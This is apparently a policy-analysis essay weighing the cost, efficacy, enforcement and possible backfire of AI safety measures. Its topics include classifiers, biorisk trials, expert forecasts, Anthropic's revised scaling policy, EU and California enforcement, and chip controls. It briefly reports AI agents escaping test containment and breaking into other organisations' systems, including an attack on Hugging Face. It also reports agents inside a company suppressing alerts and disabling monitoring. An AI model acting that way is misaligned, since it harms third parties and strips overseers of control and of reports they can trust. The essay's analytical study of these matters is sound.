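The evidence about cost is stronger. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The new system needs about 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous generation did. A cheaper safeguard has a lower break-even risk, so the saving is a gain even if the new classifiers are no harder to get past than the old ones.

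AI companies have relied on containment, meaning the barriers that keep an AI agent inside its test environment, but it has failed in practice. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. In some cases, the barriers failed because of configuration mistakes.

### Whether the answers would have helped anyone

A filter can prevent only as much harm as the model would otherwise have made possible. Researchers call the extra ability a person gets from a model "uplift", and the evidence on it is mixed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) can let people with limited training in bioscience perform at or above expert level, though all the tasks were done on a computer.

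In a laboratory, the result was very different. The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to carry out tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with all the materials but little instruction. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several LLMs from the summer of 2025, some with biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6% of the internet-only group completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of the LLM group, which would be five people and four people if the groups were roughly equal in size.

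Taken at face value, the trial implies that even a perfect filter on those models would have done almost nothing to stop novices from making a virus, however well it did against paid testers. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the LLMs, and those models are now more than a year old. They might also have been more useful to people with some laboratory training.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an earlier experiment on planning instead of laboratory work. The research organisation RAND had teams drawn from 45 participants plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with an LLM as well. The teams with an LLM did not produce significantly better plans. The models were even older, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it is another case where a safeguard would have had little to prevent.

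Even a large uplift might not raise the risk by the same factor. Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to imagine that, in a repeat of the trial, 25% of the LLM group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. Their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold rise in the success rate therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and because outbreaks can also start with accidents in professional laboratories. On those figures, a safeguard that removed the whole uplift would bring the risk back to about 0.3%, an efficacy of 57%.

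### What forecasters expect safeguards to achieve

Nobody can directly measure a policy's effect on catastrophes, so people have to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that did this for specific safeguards. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming AI had reached one of 13 levels of capability, and again with safeguards in place.

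The median expert's estimate was 0.3% with no assumption about AI, and 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise the influenza virus. With that same AI capability, the estimate was 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

The safeguards should be judged against a risk of 1.25%, the risk in the same scenario without them, rather than the 0.3% that the institute calls its baseline. They remove 0.85 percentage points of the 1.25%, an implied efficacy of 68%, and almost nine tenths of the 0.95 points that AI had added. The abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, mentions a rise to 1.5% right before it mentions the fall to 0.4%. The 1.5% comes from different scenarios, such as one in which AI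 matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments, so comparing it with the 0.4% would give a misleading efficacy of 73%.

An annual reduction of 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low American figure used earlier, the package passes the cost-benefit test if it costs less than about $6 billion a year. This holds only if AI has made half of all non-experts capable of synthesising influenza. If AI had not raised the risk above 0.3%, protecting the models would achieve nothing, although screening DNA orders might still help.

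The 68% is also calculated from two medians, and the median of the experts' individual efficacy figures could be quite different. It covers a package of measures, so a government can't use it to decide between regulating AI companies and regulating DNA companies. An attacker has to get past both the AI safeguards and the screening of DNA orders, and the screening would stop some people whatever their chatbot had told them.

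The forecasters have a poor record on related questions, having both underestimated and overestimated AI. Most participants in the 2025 study thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already had. Before the Active Site trial, forecasters' median prediction was that 27% of the novices with LLMs would succeed, but only 5.2% did. The virologists' median was 40% and the superforecasters' was 16%, although with groups this small the gap could be due to chance. Nobody has yet been able to check the forecasts about safeguards in this way.

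### What experts say would work

Surveys can cover many more measures than experiments can, but they give vaguer answers. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers could take. The experts said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks named in the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks for the eight measures that did best overall.

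| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of a company's own tests | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Company structures such as board risk committees | 59–79% |
| Risk limits that trigger a halt when a model crosses them | 51–78% |
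| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

The testing law is a form of outside audit, and almost two thirds of the experts included audits among the ten measures they would combine. But some commented that auditors lack standard evaluation methods and that audits alone may miss slow or complex risks. The security researcher's objection to the law is similar.

These percentages show how many experts agree that a measure reduces risk, not how much it would reduce it. If 87% of experts agree that audits reduce a risk, they might all think that audits reduce it by only 1%. The most popular measures, such as incident reports and audits, lower risk only if somebody acts on what they reveal. The survey also asked about "systemic" risks in general, and an expert might think that reporting would reduce the number of serious cyberattacks without thinking that it would prevent human extinction.

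The experts answered assuming that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw them. That makes the survey a fairly clean test of opinion about tractability. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may therefore overstate what the measures would achieve in practice, and they didn't ask the experts to weigh the costs.

The sample is another weakness. The team invited 303 people, and those who answered included only about six from industry. Another 29 started the survey but did not finish it. The report counts at least 91% of the experts as thinking every measure technically feasible, but this is the share who did not choose the "not feasible" option. Only 24 of the 76 experts wrote anything about feasibility, and several of them doubted that current methods are good enough for risk assessments before a model is trained.

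Some of the doubts are already out of date. In 2024, experts in the survey said that filtering training data was labour-intensive and could harm a model's abilities. In the 2025 experiment with filtered biology texts, an automatic method took few resources and caused no general loss of ability, at least in small models. Uuk and colleagues themselves call for data on how incident rates change when companies adopt a measure. Researchers may be able to collect such data because minor incidents are common enough to count, but a measure that prevents minor incidents won't necessarily prevent the worst ones.

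In the later survey, Saeri and colleagues asked for probabilities with and without "pragmatic mitigations", so an efficacy can be calculated from the results. The table lists four of the survey's risks alongside the forecast for epidemics. The survey's figures are mean probabilities of a catastrophe over five years, while the forecast's are medians for a single year.

| Risk | Without the measures | With them | Implied efficacy |
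|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, if AI lets half of non-experts make influenza | 1.25% | 0.4% | 68% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Competitive races between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |

Saeri and colleagues defined pragmatic mitigations only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by organisations and governments, because they worried that details would anchor the answers. One expert may therefore have imagined mandatory audits and strict liability, and another voluntary guidelines. The 44% for dangerous capabilities is an average across whatever policies the experts imagined.

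The wording may also have encouraged optimism, since calling efforts "cost-effective" suggests that they achieve something. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which mitigations would work or how tractable each risk is, and they suggest another survey to find out.

### Whether people disagree more about efficacy or about risk

The implied efficacies in the table range from 39% to 68%, a factor of less than two. Estimates of the risk itself appear to vary much more. Among the 77 forecasters who predicted the laboratory trial, the middle half of the estimates for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

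The comparison is misleading because the efficacies are calculated from group averages, while the risk estimates come from individuals. Group averages for risk can also be close together, as they were for the LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters in their forecasts for 2100. The published averages don't show how much individual experts disagree about efficacy. But Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, and each expert who rated a risk did so with and without mitigations, so someone could calculate an efficacy for each expert and compare the spread of those efficacies with the spread of the same experts' risk estimates.

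The ratio between estimates is also a poor measure of disagreement about efficacy. If the typical expert estimates efficacy at 50%, an optimist's estimate can be at most twice that, but a pessimist's can be 1%, zero or even negative. The pessimists matter most for policy, because no level of risk justifies a costly measure that doesn't work. The survey by Uuk and colleagues suggests there may be quite a few of them. Up to 49% of the experts did not agree that input and output filtering would reduce one of the four risks, although some of them were neutral or unsure.

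Evidence can bring such people closer together. When Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again after the trial, 65 of the 77 replied. Of those, 26 had lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk and nine had raised it. The range covered by the middle half of the estimates had narrowed noticeably. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, so the trial may not explain all of the change. But in the 2022 tournament, where participants could exchange arguments but had no experiment to settle them, neither side changed its view much.

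## Enforceability: whether a measure is carried out

Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume that companies would carry out each measure well under a competent regulator. In practice, a developer bound by the testing law might skip the test, and a developer in another country might not have to take it. The law's effect then depends on its *coverage* (how much of the dangerous activity it applies to), on *detection* (whether anyone would notice a breach) and on *consequence* (whether someone would then correct it).

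### From enforcement to compliance

Suppose developers around the world have 100 opportunities to profit by releasing a frontier model untested, and they take all of them. The testing law applies to 80 of these releases. The regulator notices 40 of the 80 breaches and forces the company to withdraw the model in 20 cases. Coverage of 80%, detection of 50% and correction of 50% multiply to only 20% of untested models withdrawn. Perfect detection would raise this to just 40% if the other two rates stayed the same.

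The 20% may still be too high. It is based on the assumption that all breaches are equally dangerous, but the company most willing to hide a model could be the one whose model is most dangerous. A withdrawal also counts as a success even if the model has already been in use for six months.

Compliance can be much higher than 20%, because the calculation assumes that every developer cheats whenever cheating is profitable, and the risk of a penalty can make it unprofitable. A developer covered by the law has a 25% chance of being caught and corrected. If skipping the test is worth $100 million to it, and correction comes with a fine, any fine above $400 million makes cheating lose money on average. In the simplest case, such a fine deters all 80 breaches, so a regulator able to correct only 20 of them gets 80% compliance. If the fine deters half of the 80, the regulator corrects 10 of the other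 40, and the law prevents or corrects 50 breaches out of 100. A fine of $1 million would deter almost nobody. No fine would deter a developer that expects the first company to reach some level of AI to win everything.

These differences affect how much risk the law removes. If full compliance with the testing law would remove 10% of the baseline risk, preventing or correcting half of the breaches removes about 5%, and preventing or correcting a fifth removes about 2%. The law costs 0.01% of *L*, so the break-even risk rises from 0.1% under full compliance to 0.2% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. Ada estimates the risk at 0.5%, so poor enforcement alone would leave her indifferent to a law she supported when she assumed full compliance.

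### Promises to the White House

Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty, so compliance depends on reputation and on what companies would have done anyway. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the 16 companies that signed eight such commitments in 2023 and 2024 kept them. The commitments included having outsiders attack the companies' models to find weaknesses and protecting the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

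The team split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

Scores averaged 53.3% and ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. The companies closest to the frontier scored above the overall average. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

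The companies did badly on protecting model weights, which matters a great deal if a stolen model could help with an attack. Eleven companies scored zero, and the other five each met at most two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the higher figure can't be right because these scores allow an average of at most 20.8%.

A zero means that a company published no adequate evidence of keeping a promise, though it may still have kept it. Some companies may withhold details about their security to protect it. Other scores are too high. The average for watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI content was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no audio or images got full marks. Every company got a point for describing what its models can do, which also helps to market them. The scores therefore don't show how far the commitments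 changed behaviour, but they do show that detection was poor, since more than a year after most of the promises, outsiders couldn't verify compliance with nearly half of them. The White House had created no mechanism for checking.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A company can also change its promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed the safeguards the company would need before its models reached certain levels of capability. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, drops the commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

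Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the company's reasons. One is that the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic also blames a political climate hostile to regulation. It thinks some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to implement alone, and cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and probably requiring help from the national security community.

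The ambiguity is a problem for laws too. Anthropic had full access to its own models and still couldn't tell whether they had crossed some of its thresholds. An outside regulator enforcing a similar rule would usually know less, so it might fail to detect a breach even when the company is honest.

Williams and Freund also cite two arguments that Anthropic makes in the policy. The first is that if the company paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead. The second is that the old rules gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

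Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the new version. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, because doing so would no longer visibly break a promise, as it would have under the old policy. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies and use Anthropic's as an excuse. But they had never thought a pause likely. Earlier versions contained an escape clause, broadened in 2024, that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Existing safeguards stay in place under the new version, and Williams and Freund came to think that an honest weaker policy is better than a strict one that the company wouldn't follow.

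Other critics have been harsher. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the revision among actions he thinks are at odds with Anthropic's reputation for safety. Calvin says the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk.

If Williams and Freund are right that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, dropping the pledge does little to reduce compliance. It does more to hinder detection, because critics have lost a clear standard for judging the company. Anthropic now promises instead a public risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it calls non-binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways past its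 biological weapons classifiers. This is useful information, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July, so anyone checking compliance must also check which version applied at the time.

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic postponed training a model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said it might wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. So a company can slow down without having promised to. But Anthropic alone decides when the safeguards are good enough to resume, and it could have decided not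 to wait at all.

### What the laws can do so far

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a Swiss news report from cash.ch, adds that the higher amount applies and that inadequate safeguards can trigger the fine.

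For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion. With the 25% chance of correction from the earlier example, the expected fine is $375 million, more than enough to deter a company from skipping a test to gain $100 million. Even a fine a little over a quarter of the maximum would be enough, since any fine above $400 million would make the expected fine larger than the gain. The Act doesn't reserve its largest fines for the largest dangers. Its ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images carries a higher maximum of €35 million or 7%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

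The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered the safety and security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but cash.ch reported in October that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance.

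Anyone can see that a summary is missing, but outsiders can't easily tell a badly protected data centre from a well-protected one. Early enforcement may therefore reveal more about paperwork than about dangerous conduct. If the answers it receives are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. There appear to have been no fines under these rules as of early December 2026.

California's main AI safety law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. As passed in 2025, it allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a violation has a 25% chance of being penalized, the expected cost is at most $250,000. That is trivial for a company that size,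 so bad publicity is probably the main deterrent.

SB 53 also lets each company write the plan it must follow, so a company can comply fully and still do little if its plan is weak. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate "compliance framework" for SB 53, with no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Even a perfect regulator couldn't fix this gap in coverage, because a company can't breach provisions that its framework doesn't contain.

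In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). As with the European training summaries, outsiders could spot the alleged breach because a document was missing.

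The state's largest action so far concerns the July attack on Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which come from much older and broader laws than SB 53.

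Those laws may also allow a heavier consequence. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled yet, and the suit came four months after the attack. The complaint also cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A regulator that depends on a developer's reports can't rely on them if the developer's own monitoring is unreliable.

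New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody could have violated it yet. The version Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### Verifying a limit on training

A national law can't bind a foreign government, so a worldwide limit on frontier training would need an agreement whose members could check on one another. Suppose the agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the amount of computing above which SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40% of that during training. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take

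10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 45 megawatts, about as much as tens of thousands of American homes.

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, so governments could register each chip as it leaves the factory and later check that a random sample is still where the owner says. The register could contain some errors, but it would have to be accurate enough for inspectors to notice if 32,000 chips went missing and ended up in one place.

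They would then have to find out what the registered chips are doing, since a data centre running a chatbot and one training a forbidden model can contain the same machines. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the recorded training to check that it produces those weights. If the developer had used the chips for something else, its record wouldn't account for the snapshots.

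A large training run needs many engineers, and any of them could report it if they had a safe channel and protection from retaliation. Insiders might also reveal chips that were never registered.

The most detailed recent case for feasibility is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. They find that states could eventually check compliance through six largely independent approaches, based on security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and personnel, including whistleblowers. No single approach would have to be very reliable. If each independently had a 30% chance of exposing a secret run, all six together would have an 88% chance. That figure would be lower if a government that can defeat one approach is also better at defeating the others, as it might be. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the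 technologies have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that such an agreement would be very unstable even if countries wanted it. His argument, as quoted in Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, is that AI able to match humans could quickly produce far more capable AI, which might then invent weapons or hacking methods that disarm a rival. A country that got three months ahead would win, so each would have an enormous incentive to break the agreement just before that point.

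This argument depends heavily on how sudden the jump in capability would be, as well as on incentives. If a secret run needs six months to produce a decisive lead and inspectors find it after one, other countries have five months to respond. If it needs only three weeks, monthly inspections may come too late. People who expect a very sudden jump often also have high estimates of the risk, so the people most worried about AI may also have the most reason to doubt that a treaty would hold.

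Better training methods could also weaken any agreement, though more slowly. If the computing needed for a given level of capability halved every year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take 4,000 in three years, and inspectors would have to search for much smaller sites. The agreement would need to lower its limit regularly.

### What chip export controls show

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are meant to keep chips from Chinese buyers, whereas a training agreement would require monitoring how everyone uses them. The controls are still the best available test of whether governments can keep count of chips when buyers want to evade the rules.

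The first American export rules on AI chips had a gap in coverage. They set technical limits, and Nvidia designed a chip for China, the H800, that stayed within them. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. American officials extended the rules to cover the H800 in 2023. The limits have also been loosened. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

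Detection has been uneven too. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median is more than four times the 32,000 chips in the training example, although smuggled chips are probably spread over many buyers and harder to combine into one cluster. The width of the range matters for a treaty because an inspector who couldn't tell 10,000 missing chips from 200,000 couldn't rule out a forbidden training run.

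The US has enforced its chip export controls in some cases. In December 2025, for instance, the Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At around $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips.

The chip controls seem to have hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was his company's problem. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. Nobody knows what the gap would be without the controls, because American companies also have more money and had a head start, and the controls may have pushed Chinese companies to train more efficiently.

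Whether partial enforcement counts as success depends on the aim. A control that lets through a tenth of the chips a country wants can still slow the country down, because it must do without the rest. A ban on the largest training runs could fail with the same leakage, because the chips that get through might be enough for one such run.

### Enforcement as a choice

Weak enforcement results partly from decisions that governments could reverse. Grunewald and Fist pointed out that the agency responsible for the chip controls had one export control officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australia, although smugglers often send chips through Southeast Asia. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Amodei supports, would, as introduced in 2025, require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*,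 the European AI Office has set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to help test models.

Attitudes to regulation can change quickly after an incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a pause in AI development infeasible but proposes legislation requiring tests, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. Mathur reports that the proposal would let regulators block a model's training, internal use or release.

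How much a government should pay for enforcement depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a bigger budget for inspectors would raise compliance with the testing law from 50% to 80%, and so raise its efficacy from 5% to 8%. If the budget costs 0.03% of *L*, it breaks even at a baseline risk of 0.03% / 3% = 1%. Ben, who puts the risk at 5%, would pay for the inspectors, while Ada, who puts it at 0.5%, would not. They could agree that the law is poorly enforced and still disagree about whether to fund better enforcement, because they disagree about *p*. Persuading a government that the risk is larger may also make its measures more effective, because the government may then spend more on enforcing them.

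But money can't immediately produce a test that settles whether a model has crossed an ambiguous threshold, or make another country accept inspectors. Access is hard to get even when companies volunteer it. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks they have delivered less, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that mandatory tests and audits will have any effect unless the law specifies what happens after a bad result. A legislator voting on the testing law should therefore estimate its effect from the compliance she expects under the budget and powers the government is likely to provide, and treat better enforcement as a separate measure with its own cost.

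## Backfire: whether a measure raises the risk

The testing law backfires only if it makes an AI catastrophe more likely, for example by driving developers to a country that requires no tests. If every dangerous model passes the test, the law fails, but the risk stays where it was. The law can also do harm without backfiring. Suppose it delays a new cancer drug by a year because the model that would have discovered the drug hasn't been tested yet. Patients die that year because of the law, but their deaths don't make a catastrophe more likely.

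Opponents of a measure often argue both that it would fail and that it would backfire. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that governments are unlikely to agree on a worldwide pause in AI development, and that if they did, the institutions enforcing it might turn into a permanent tyranny. These outcomes can't happen at once, since a ban that everyone ignores gives little power to those enforcing it. But partial compliance could be worse than either full compliance or none if only careful developers obey the ban.

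Whether tyranny counts as a backfire depends on how catastrophe is defined. If it means the death of a tenth of humanity, a permanent world dictatorship that kills fewer people is a harmful side effect of the pause but not a backfire. The same dictatorship is a backfire if catastrophe includes any permanent loss of humanity's freedom.

### Fixed and proportional backfire

A fixed backfire adds a hazard, *h*, whose size doesn't depend on the baseline risk, *p*. If the measure also removes a share *e* of the baseline risk, the total risk changes by *h* − *p* × *e*. Suppose a measure removes 10% of the baseline risk but adds a hazard of 0.1 percentage points, perhaps because a government could misuse the new powers. The total risk rises by 0.05 points if the baseline is 0.5%, as Ada estimates, but falls by 0.4 points if it is 5%, as Ben estimates. The measure's net efficacy is therefore −10%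 on Ada's estimate and 8% on Ben's, so they disagree about whether it helps only because they disagree about the size of the baseline risk.

Without the new hazard, a measure breaks even when *p* × *e* × *L* equals its cost *C*. If the hazard has probability *h* and would cause the same loss *L*, the break-even risk becomes (*C* / *L* + *h*) / *e*. With a hazard of 0.1 percentage points, the break-even risk of the two-year pause rises from 2% to 3%, and Ben still votes for it. The break-even risk of the testing law rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, and Ada now votes against it.

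A proportional backfire multiplies the original risk. If a measure does nothing except multiply the risk by 1.1, Ada's estimate rises from 0.5% to 0.55% and Ben's from 5% to 5.5%. Ben therefore has ten times as much reason to oppose the measure, and convincing Ada that AI is more dangerous would make her oppose it more strongly.

Many measures might reduce the risk in one way and increase it proportionally in another. Suppose the pause removes 10% of the risk but multiplies the rest by 1.1. The risk is then 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the original, so the pause's efficacy is 1%, its break-even risk is 20% and Ben votes against it. If the multiplier is above 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, the pause raises the risk whatever the baseline is. People who think AI is very dangerous can dismiss a small fixed hazard, but they have the most reason to worry about a proportional one, because it adds more risk when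 the baseline is higher.

### Moving development to less careful developers

When GPT-4 was the most capable model and campaigners wanted a moratorium on training stronger ones, Belrose expected any real moratorium to cover some Western countries and leave out others. Researchers who cared little about safety would then join developers in the other countries, sometimes remotely. Illegal labs would rent computing power abroad, and governments outside the pause would spend heavily to get ahead while they could. As a result, the first dangerous system would be more likely to come from people who took fewer precautions.

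In an invented example, a careful developer's system has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless developer's has a 9% chance. If the careful developers are 80% likely to build the first dangerous system, the risk is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%. If a pause that binds only the careful developers lowers that likelihood to 60%, the risk rises to 6%, which is 1.2 times as high. Safety research during the pause would then have to reduce the risk by a sixth to bring it back to 5%.

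American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei has called for a slower pace, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he also warns that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

Advocates of a pause reply that they never wanted one country to act alone. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, supports pausing large training runs through a multilateral agreement. According to Fudan University, Anthropic proposed something similar in 2026, a verified pause by leading labs in several countries, and warned that one lab stopping alone would accomplish much less. Belrose had already argued that people who support a national pause as a stopgap until an international one can't assume the international agreement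 will follow, so they have to say whether the stopgap would be worse than nothing if it doesn't.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very fast, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that an American slowdown would reduce the risk even if China didn't join. The group puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It thinks Chinese companies owe much of their progress to American algorithms and to "distillation" (training a model on the answers of a better one), so if American companies stopped, China would have less to copy and would take about a year to catch up. The United States could speed up again before then. The group also says American companies can't yet keep state hackers out, so racing ahead might give China the same systems almost immediately.

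If the group's one-year estimate is right, a short American pause wouldn't move the frontier abroad. The two-year pause that Ada and Ben considered would move it, unless China joined during the first year. Even a short pause might use up time that would be more valuable later, when the systems are more dangerous. The group's estimate also has little data behind it. *America First*, a blog post with a similar argument, acknowledges that it is speculating and suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models.

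A company's pause might also persuade others to follow, because it would be so expensive. In a comment on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a piece of fiction about such a pause, its author argues that the effect on the world would be huge. But China's state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and claimed that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, as Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, Amodei had also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and combining a slowdown with measures against China may well make China less willing to slow down.

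No government has yet stopped frontier AI training for long, so the claim that a halt would push development elsewhere is still a prediction. The competition that would drive this shift is real, but nobody knows how many researchers or how much investment would move.

### Storing up computing power

A pause on training wouldn't stop chips from improving. Belrose points out that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips, which most AI runs on, doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could quickly train far more capable models without having studied models of intermediate capability.

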